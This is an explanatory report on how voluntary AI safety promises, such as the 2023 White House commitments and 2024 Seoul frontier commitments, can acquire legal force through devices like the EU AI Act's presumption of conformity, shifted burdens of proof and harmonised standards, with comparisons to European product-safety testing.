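# How voluntary AI safety codes and promises become legally binding

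## How a voluntary promise can come to have legal force

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without any law requiring it to. Developers of artificial intelligence have made many since 2023, including promises to test their models before release, to guard them against theft, and in some cases to stop work on a model whose risks they cannot contain. Breaking such a promise usually carries no legal penalty, but legislators and courts have several established ways to turn a voluntary promise or code into something that a judge or regulator can act on. Most of these methods are older than AI and come from fields such as product safety and company law.

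Contract law rarely makes a public, voluntary safety promise binding. In common-law countries a contract needs an exchange between parties who mean to bind themselves, and a company that posts a safety policy on its website has normally exchanged nothing with anyone. American courts make an exception for a person who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result, but someone harmed by an AI system will rarely have read the developer's policy or acted on it. There is also no statute to enforce, since by definition none required the conduct. The claimant must also be a person whose own legal right is at stake or a public authority with power to act, and a promise to the public at large gives no particular person a right. A company can write the same promise into a contract with a customer, who can then sue on it, but the rest of the public still cannot.

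Under the definition of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, and some body must be able to demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Rost compares six AI governance arrangements and rates voluntary commitments by AI laboratories as having the weakest institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but few people are likely to disagree with this one.

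### The main promises

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers:

- internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- sharing information about risks;
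- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws;
- marking AI-generated sound and images;
- public reports on what models can and cannot do;
- research on risks to society;
- using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version's model-specific commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4.

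The White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered the same issues. Some called for third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen signatories, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more by February 2025. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, before the next summit, in France. Signatories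 also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

A promise to publish a document by a given date is among the easiest to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the signatories, who by then numbered twenty, had not done so by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists six with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It also notes that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung's framework concerned AI running on devices, so these are probably the other two. The commitments specify no consequence for failing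 to publish.

The frameworks that do exist are also voluntary commitments, but more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses those of twelve developers. Much of their content consists of plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual accountability provisions as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight, and finds similar intentions to update the policy from time to time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, starting in September 2023, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. A promise that a company can rewrite is a weak constraint on that company, even if the revisions improve the framework and are needed to keep it current.

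The newest pledge is a one-page accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The phrase "morally binding" is President Trump's. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the commitments were voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

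### How far companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to find out whether companies keep such promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, giving 480 company-indicator pairs. A company scored 1 if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Where an indicator depended on a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

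The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those who joined in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

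Scores varied even more between commitments than one might expect from the overall average:

| Commitment | Average score, 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
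| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest score overstates the companies' performance because half of them make no audio or visual models and so passed without doing anything, though the eight that do make such models still averaged 83.9%. The lowest score, for weight security, is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 17% and its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in one count and full marks in the other. Either figure is the lowest of the eight results. On individual indicators, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

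The 53% figure measures how much of their compliance companies could demonstrate to an outsider, not the share of promises they kept. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company might have guarded its weights very well, said nothing about it for good security reasons, and scored zero. Scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even where other conduct pointed in the opposite direction. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some of the wording was too vague to score with much confidence, and some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as tighter security for model weights at companies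 that largely do not develop models. For legal purposes, demonstrable compliance may be the more useful measure, since a court or regulator also works from what someone can show.

### Five questions to ask of any device

A legal device can give a voluntary promise the legal force it lacks on its own, but devices differ considerably in how much force they add and who can rely on it. Five questions help distinguish them.

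1. **Who writes the rule?** It may be the company, an industry body, a regulator or a legislature. Whoever writes it can usually also weaken it.
2. **What makes it apply to a company?** Possible triggers include a signature, the sale of a product in a given market, a stock-exchange listing, or the size of the company or its models.
3. **Who must prove what?** The answer often decides the case.
4. **Who enforces it?** A regulator, a state attorney general, an injured person and a shareholder have very different budgets and motives.
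5. **What does a breach cost?** A company may face a fine, damages or exclusion from a market. It may also lose nothing more than a legal advantage that it would otherwise have had.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the facts are not proved. Suppose a tenant claims to have ended a lease by letter, and the landlord denies receiving one. Because the tenant relies on the letter, the tenant has to prove that it arrived. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the tenant loses and continues to owe rent.

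A rebuttable presumption is a rule that once someone proves one fact, the court will assume a second fact until the other side shows otherwise. For example, courts in many places presume that a correctly addressed and posted letter reached its destination. A tenant who needs to show that her landlord received a letter then only has to prove that she posted it to the right address. The landlord must produce evidence that it went astray, such as a fire at the sorting office that week. Without such evidence the landlord loses, whereas without the presumption the tenant would have lost.

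Presumptions also vary in strength. Under the default rule for civil cases in American federal courts, the landlord would only have to produce some evidence of non-arrival, and the tenant would then still have to persuade the court. Under a stronger presumption, the landlord would have to persuade the court of non-arrival.

The burden of proof matters more than usual with AI, because the developer holds the test results, training records and internal emails that could settle a dispute. An injured outsider who bears that burden may lose a good case for lack of documents. The scoring rule in the White House study in effect put the burden on the companies, because it counted silence as failure. If Wang and colleagues had marked a company down only on positive evidence of a breach, the same public documents would probably have produced far higher scores.

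### A sample pledge

One invented example will serve for comparing the devices. Imagine that an AI developer puts this sentence on its website:

> Before releasing a model we will have an outside evaluator test it for dangerous cyber capability and publish the result.

Cyber capability here means skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The promise is a fairly good one because it specifies a definite action, a deadline and an output that anyone can look for. Real companies have struggled to keep similar promises. Of the sixteen signatories in the White House study, eight could show external red-teaming of any kind and five had reported safety evaluations. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had done both. A closer parallel comes from Britain, where four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release.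 In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The sample pledge also has obvious gaps. It doesn't define "outside", so it permits an evaluator that the developer owns or governs, one that has other significant business with the developer, or one whose payment depends on its findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, would rule out all three. "Releasing" might or might not include a preview for selected customers, or use inside the company. "The result" could mean a full report or just the word "passed". The developer also never promised to act on what the evaluator found, so it could publish an alarming result and release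 the model the same day without breaking its word.

Suppose a developer pledges to have its models tested by outsiders, then releases one with no outside test at all. The pledge applied only because the developer wrote and announced it, and the developer can delete it from its website. Nobody has authority to start a proceeding for breach of the pledge itself. The developer suffers some embarrassment and perhaps loses some customers or staff. If the model then helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital may have a claim in negligence, but it would have to base that claim on the developer's general duty of care, and the pledge would be at most a piece of evidence.

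To change any of those answers, some rule outside the pledge has to refer to it, or to the practice it describes. Lawmakers have already done this for AI in a few places. The EU lets providers use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under its AI Act, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Other rules, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, were there all along. Depending on the device, the same sentence on the same website becomes something quite different:

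| Device | What it turns the sample pledge into |
|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to meet a broader legal duty: if a standard prescribes the test, regulators assume that a developer who follows it complies, until someone shows otherwise |
| Comply or explain | A choice between having the test done and stating publicly why not |
| Reversed burden of proof | A risk in court: after an accident, a developer who skipped the test has to prove that the omission did not cause the harm |
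| Safe harbour | A shield: a developer who had the test done escapes some or all liability |
| Code as evidence of the standard of care | A benchmark for what a careful developer does, which a court may weigh but need not follow |
| Statute on safety frameworks | A legal duty to do what the developer's own framework promises, with a penalty for breach |
| Consumer-protection law | A statement to the public, over which the authorities can sue if it is deceptive |

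## Presumption of conformity: how a technical standard gains legal effect

A presumption of conformity allows a company to show that it obeys a broadly worded law by following a detailed technical standard. European product law has worked this way since 1985 for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same method for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Following the standard is optional, but a company that does so can expect regulators to accept its product as lawful unless they find evidence that it isn't.

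Before 1985 the European Community tried to write technical detail into its legislation. Ministers had to agree unanimously on matters such as the design of tractor seats, which took years. In a resolution of 7 May 1985 they adopted the New Approach. Legislators would set only essential requirements, the broad duties a product must meet, and European standards bodies would work out the detail. The standards would stay voluntary. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to the standards met the essential requirements, while a manufacturer who chose a different design would have to prove that the product met those requirements.

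Two later acts turned this policy into general rules. Legislators writing a new product law draw on Decision 768/2008, which contains model clauses, including the presumption of conformity and a choice of procedures for checking a product. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how the European Commission deals with the three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which are private organisations.

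### From essential requirement to presumption

1. The European Parliament and the Council adopt a law with essential requirements. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and gives no figure for any of them.
2. Under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission asks one or more of the standards bodies to write a standard. Its request lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. The bodies may decline.
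3. A technical committee writes the draft. National standards bodies appoint the experts, collect comments in a public enquiry and vote on the result.
4. The Commission assesses the finished text. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The reference consists of a number and a title, without the text. Lawyers call this step citation, and it makes the text a harmonised standard with legal effect.
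5. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The effect starts on the day of publication, as the European Commission (2026) noted in April when it amended its list of standards for medical devices.

The European Commission described its checks on AI standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its officials attend the drafting meetings as non-voting observers and assess the final text against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should set requirements for the product, not for the maker's competence or resources. It should also avoid interpreting the law, which is difficult because the law's key word, "appropriate", is open to interpretation.

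### What the presumption does and does not do

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A company that follows a standard on accuracy therefore gets no presumption that it meets the cybersecurity requirements. Each cited AI standard will have an annex showing which of its clauses cover which legal requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

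Authorities can also rebut the presumption, so the Commission overstated its effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, can find that a system breaks the law because the standard itself has shortcomings. Under Article 82, it can order changes even to a system that fully complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption also applies only if the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) followed the standard, so an authority doesn't need to rebut it when the provider only claimed to.

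Suppose a provider sells software that ranks job applicants, and has tested its accuracy exactly as a harmonised standard prescribes. If an authority suspects that the software does badly on applicants with foreign diplomas, it must gather evidence of this and explain why the result breaches the Act despite the test. If the provider had ignored the standard, it would have had to describe in its technical documentation what it did instead and show that this met the legal requirement. The authority could then act simply because the explanation was inadequate. The Act does not specify how strong the authority's evidence must be when the provider has followed the standard, and no court has yet had to decide.

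Companies can lawfully comply without following the standard, but few are likely to do so. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that legislators gave standards a key role because the Act's high-risk requirements are deliberately abstract and companies find them hard to implement. A company that doesn't follow the standard must therefore argue about what the law means as well as what its product does. A small firm without a legal department may have little practical choice but to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

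### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. For most of the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including recruitment, credit and education, the provider does this itself. It checks the system and its documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outsider verifies beforehand that the provider followed the standard it names.

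Other systems may need certification by a notified body, usually a private firm, that a member state has authorised to certify products. Among the uses listed in Annex III, this currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Harmonised standards have a second legal effect here, because a provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied the relevant standards in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. A similar rule covers AI inside products such as lifts and toys under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Where the product's own law lets a manufacturer avoid outside certification by following standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also applies standards or official substitutes that cover all the AI Act's requirements for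 high-risk systems.

Under the Act's *Article 32*, as published by the European Commission, authorities also presume that notified bodies, which are certifiers, satisfy the Act's conditions for that role if they meet the relevant cited standards. This is convenient, but it adds another layer of trust, and a certificate does not rule out fraud. For example, a French manufacturer filled certified breast implants with industrial silicone.

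### When a standard is defective or missing

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard if they consider that it does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, keep it with restrictions, or withdraw it. Withdrawal ends the presumption of conformity, but companies may still use the standard. An injured person or a campaign group cannot start this procedure and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

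Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications if no adequate standard is available. These are technical rules in an implementing act, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may do this only in certain cases, such as when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

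Common specifications let the Commission act without the standards bodies, but it has been reluctant to use them. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any for AI, despite its concern about delays, and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Writing dozens of technical rules would require expertise found mostly in industry and the standards committees, so the threat of bypassing the standards bodies is probably less credible than Article 41 suggests.

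### What the Court of Justice has held

A dispute over building materials led the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had bought crushed rock to go under the floors of a building in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building, and the company sued its supplier under Irish sales law. A harmonised standard covered such rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the standard.

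The Court can interpret only EU law, so it first had to decide whether a standard written by a private body counted as EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, October 2016), it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published the reference, because the standard has legal effects and the Commission controls the process from the request to publication. But the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to prove a breach of the builder's contract, and the presumption did not settle whether the rock was of merchantable quality under Irish law. A manufacturer can therefore benefit from the presumption before a regulator and still be liable to a customer for breach of contract.

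People usually have to buy standards to read them, though if standards are law, access should presumably be free. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed the General Court's ruling (C-588/21 P), holding that the rule of law and free access to the law created an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

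The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards on request, but reads the ruling narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that a draft has no legal effect before citation and so is not yet part of EU law. Minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never become part of EU law, and the Commission says it must refuse to release them where this would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This reasoning is legally defensible, but it means that, apart from the public enquiry, people gain the right to read a standard only when they can no longer influence it.

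### Private bodies writing public law

The Commission says that its role is to ensure legal certainty and that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. Private, unelected standards bodies control that content, so a voter who thinks a standard tolerates too many errors has no obvious person to hold responsible. This also raises a constitutional concern, because in *Meroni* (1958) the Court of Justice restricted the transfer of wide discretionary powers to outside bodies, and choosing an acceptable error rate for recruitment software looks a lot like discretion. The usual defence is that standards are voluntary and the Commission takes the final decision. The argument that standards are voluntary becomes weaker as departing from them becomes more costly.

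Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took these concerns about AI standards to the Ombudsman in 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The group had already asked for the affiliations and some of the minutes, and the Commission had replied that it did not hold them.

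Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), all the committee's current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Its online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not who employs that expert. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. These rules may help competitors speak frankly, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whose interests shaped a clause.

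The standards bodies defend their process as consensus-based and open to participants. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment follow the committee's work. The small-business organisation chairs the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. The consumer organisation, ANEC, reported in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts had contributed to the first standard from the beginning. The bodies also defend their copyright, because their national members sell the standards and free publication would threaten that income.

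The Commission has no official statistics on the balance of interests in JTC 21. It cites a questionnaire launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders cannot verify this without the experts' affiliations, and it is unclear how many of the "independents" work for industry clients. A head count also doesn't reflect the cost of attending years of meetings. The Commission's grants to the four organisations average about €4.2 million a year in total, across all fields of standardisation, and the environmental one seems only to monitor the AI work. The Commission reasonably adds that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of standards. But companies that help to write a standard have an interest in one that their products already meet.

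The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the complainant. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asks the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that draft the standards. Her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

### The AI standards and the postponed duties

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. It replaced the request in 2025 to match the Act's final text. The subjects of the requested standards include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as the provider's quality management system and the conformity assessment.

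The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. The standard describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Using it might have saved time, but the Commission decided against it because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by risk. Management standards of this kind typically treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well and still expose other people to considerable risk of harm.

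About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could have serious unintended consequences and undermine consensus, which is the bodies' main claim to legitimacy.

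EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to gain a presumption of conformity and so far appears to be the only one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the presumption took effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. JTC 21 has also adopted some international standards, for instance on terminology, but without citation these carry no presumption.

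EN 18286 is an odd first case because it covers how a company organises itself rather than what its product does. A provider with an exemplary quality system could still sell inaccurate software, and the presumption would not cover the inaccuracy. The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the presumption applies to Article 17. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Regulators will probably treat the presumption as effective, because the 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both sections and the Commission requested and cited the standard for Article 17. A court that reads Article 40(1) literally might hesitate to do the same.

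Anyone can buy the standard, for example from the online shop iTeh (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Now that the standard has been cited, anyone should also be able to request it from the Commission under the Public.Resource.Org ruling.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and said that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement may therefore permanently exempt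 some systems that the original timetable would have covered.

A provider can comply with the duties without using any standards, but legislators were unwilling to enforce vague requirements on companies that had no agreed way to meet them. This gives the drafters, and any participant who benefits from delay, an influence over when the duties apply that the 1985 resolution did not mention. The Commission has little power to hurry a private body, though Article 40(2), as quoted in *Article 40 harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires it to ask the bodies for evidence of "their best efforts". The new dates are fixed, however, and will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

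### Can a technical standard express a fundamental right?

The New Approach developed as a way to regulate physical hazards. Engineers can agree on how much force a toy should withstand, and a laboratory can repeat the test. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against, and these are harder to specify.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 from A and 20 from B are qualified. A perfectly accurate ranking system would select exactly those people, so it would select members of A two and a half times as often. To select 35 from each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from A and accept 15 unqualified people from B. Equal accuracy and equal selection rates are both reasonable measures of fairness, but no system can achieve both here. Which matters more depends on the job, why fewer members of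 B are qualified, and what discrimination law permits, and engineers have no special authority on those questions.

The Commission's checklist makes this harder. A standard that fixes the permitted gap between groups comes close to interpreting the law, but one that lets the provider set the gap allows the kind of arbitrary choice the checklist is meant to exclude.

A standard can still require a provider to measure error rates for each group, record the results, keep logs and give a human operator a working means of stopping the system. These steps are verifiable, and without them a court or regulator would struggle to detect discrimination. But a company or official may wrongly treat completing them as proof that the system respects people's rights. The presumption covers only the requirements of the AI Act, and a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law.

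The Act also uses an instrument better suited to matters of judgement. Article 27 requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights in their own setting before they start. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027, and the duty applies from 2 December 2027. A template can help an organisation consider the right questions, but the organisation answering them has an interest in going ahead.

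### The sample pledge as a standard

The hypothetical developer promised to have an outside evaluator test each model for dangerous cyber capability before release, and to publish the result. That practice can gain legal force through a presumption of conformity only if it corresponds to a legal requirement. Article 55 fits better than the cybersecurity duty in Article 15, because it obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 15 concerns attacks on a high-risk system, not a model's ability to attack others. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for the Article 55 duty, but the Commission's current request for standards covers only high-risk systems. For now, providers subject to Article 55 rely on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

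If the Commission requested a standard for testing cyber capability, the drafters would have to close the gaps in the pledge. They would define how independent an "outside" evaluator must be, probably with advice from experts at the developers and testing firms. They would replace "release" with "placing on the market", a term with a settled meaning in EU law. The tests would be harder to standardise. They should be reproducible, but a fixed set of hacking exercises goes out of date quickly, and the results depend on how much effort and computing power the evaluator uses to draw out the model's abilities. If the standard took three years to write, its tests could cover only the abilities that worried people three years earlier. It would be safer to standardise the method (the evaluator's access, the minimum effort and the content of the report) and leave the exercises open to revision.

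The drafters might leave the promise to publish out of the standard. Article 55 requires evaluation but not publication of the full result, so a clause on publication would match no requirement in the annex and bring no presumption of conformity. If the drafters included it anyway, a company could ignore it without losing any legal advantage.

Once the standard was cited, a developer could show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it had followed the standard, and the Office would have to presume that the developer had met the evaluation duty. If the model then broke into a hospital's network during ordinary use, the Office could use that as evidence that the evaluation was inadequate. The presumption would not cover the developer's other duties, such as securing the model against theft.

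A developer that skipped the outside test would not automatically break the law, but it would have to prove that its own testing was good enough. If it could not, any fine would be for breaching Article 55. The broken promise on its website would not affect the case, so a rival that had never promised anything would be in the same position.

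## What product safety shows about voluntary standards

The presumption of conformity has applied to ordinary products for about forty years, long enough to ask whether it has made people safer. European inspectors regularly find that between a quarter and three quarters of the products they test break the rules, but they mostly test where they expect violations. American records, which include injuries and deaths, show that a voluntary standard can fail to keep people safe even when most companies follow it.

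### Failure rates in European tests

National market surveillance authorities regularly test products together in accredited laboratories. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* describes a round in which 41 authorities from 25 countries collected 656 products of seven kinds. Of these, 287 (44%) failed at least one requirement in the testing plans, and the authorities judged that 102 posed a serious risk. The number of failures rises to 375 (57%) if products with missing or incorrect warnings, markings or instructions are included.

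Failure rates in the laboratory tests varied a lot by product. A quarter of baby soothers failed, as did 40% of high chairs, 54% of small electric heaters and 72% of the holders that attach soothers to clothing. All 26 children's bicycles failed, most of them on the brakes, the steering and the chain guard.

A failure can also be fairly trivial. According to the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026), 54 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers failed (73%, slightly more than the title says). In 23 cases the problem was missing documents or markings. The authorities rated 37 of the failures as low risk and only one as serious, with some assessments still to come.

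### Why the samples mislead

The Commission warns that its 2024 results are not a "statistically robust" picture of the European market. The authorities chose product types that already worried them, and usually picked individual samples by risk as well. A random sample would almost certainly have produced a lower failure rate.

Other campaigns show how much the choice of sample matters. *Carnival costumes* (2026) reports on a campaign by AGES, Austria's health and food safety agency. The European Commission's *Toys from non-EU webshops* covers a campaign limited to toys bought from sellers outside the EU.

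| Products | How authorities obtained them | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Carnival costumes, 2026 | A national campaign in Austria | 25% |
| Seven kinds of product, 2024 | Shops and websites, mostly selected by risk | 44% |
| Gas appliances, 2026 | Shops and websites in 13 countries | 73% |
| Toys, 2021 | Only web shops outside the EU | 80–88%, depending on the child's age |

Products bought online do particularly badly in safety checks. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules* describes a test of activity toys in which 5 of 62 samples bought online passed, compared with 10 of 27 from physical shops. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that customs officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronic goods that sellers outside the EU had posted directly to consumers. More than half broke EU product standards, and laboratories found 84% of a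 smaller selection dangerous. The officers presumably sent the more suspicious items for testing, so the 84% does not apply to parcels in general.

Samples can also understate the problem. A laboratory looks only for the faults in its testing plan. In 2024 all 22 high chairs tested for chemicals passed, but three would have failed the stricter limits that the standards body adopted that year. Inspectors also see very few of the parcels that arrive from abroad, which numbered 4.6 billion in 2024. And a manufacturer that hides a defect may pass every routine check.

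Testing the same kind of product twice is more informative than comparing different campaigns. Authorities tested slime toys in 2019 and again in 2024 because so many had failed the first time. The share that released too much boron rose from 20% to 26%. It fell from 15% to 2% for drier kinds of slime but rose from 22% to 37% for sticky kinds. Both samples were selective, but the results don't suggest that five years of publicity and recalls had solved the problem.

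Testing even a perfect random sample would show only how many products meet the standard. To learn whether those products are safe, one also needs to know how many people they injure.

### Alerts and official evaluations

The European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026) reports that national authorities issued 4,671 alerts in 2025 through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. That was the most since the system began in 2003 and more than twice as many as in 2022. The Commission attributes the increase to better use of the system, and Agence Europe's *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU* (2026) adds that more goods are arriving. Countries also tend to issue more alerts when they have more inspectors, so the total cannot show whether products have become more dangerous.

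The European Commission nevertheless relied on alerts when it evaluated its market surveillance rules. Its *REFIT Evaluation* (2017) reports that the annual average number of alerts rose from 1,209 in 2006–2009 to 1,928 in 2010–2015, while the value of trade in the relevant products hardly changed. The Commission concluded that the rules were not fully effective, but elsewhere in the evaluation it treated the increase as a sign that enforcement had improved. It acknowledged that its Regulatory Scrutiny Board had given an earlier draft a negative opinion because the draft lacked "evidence-based findings and conclusions", and officials then revised the text.

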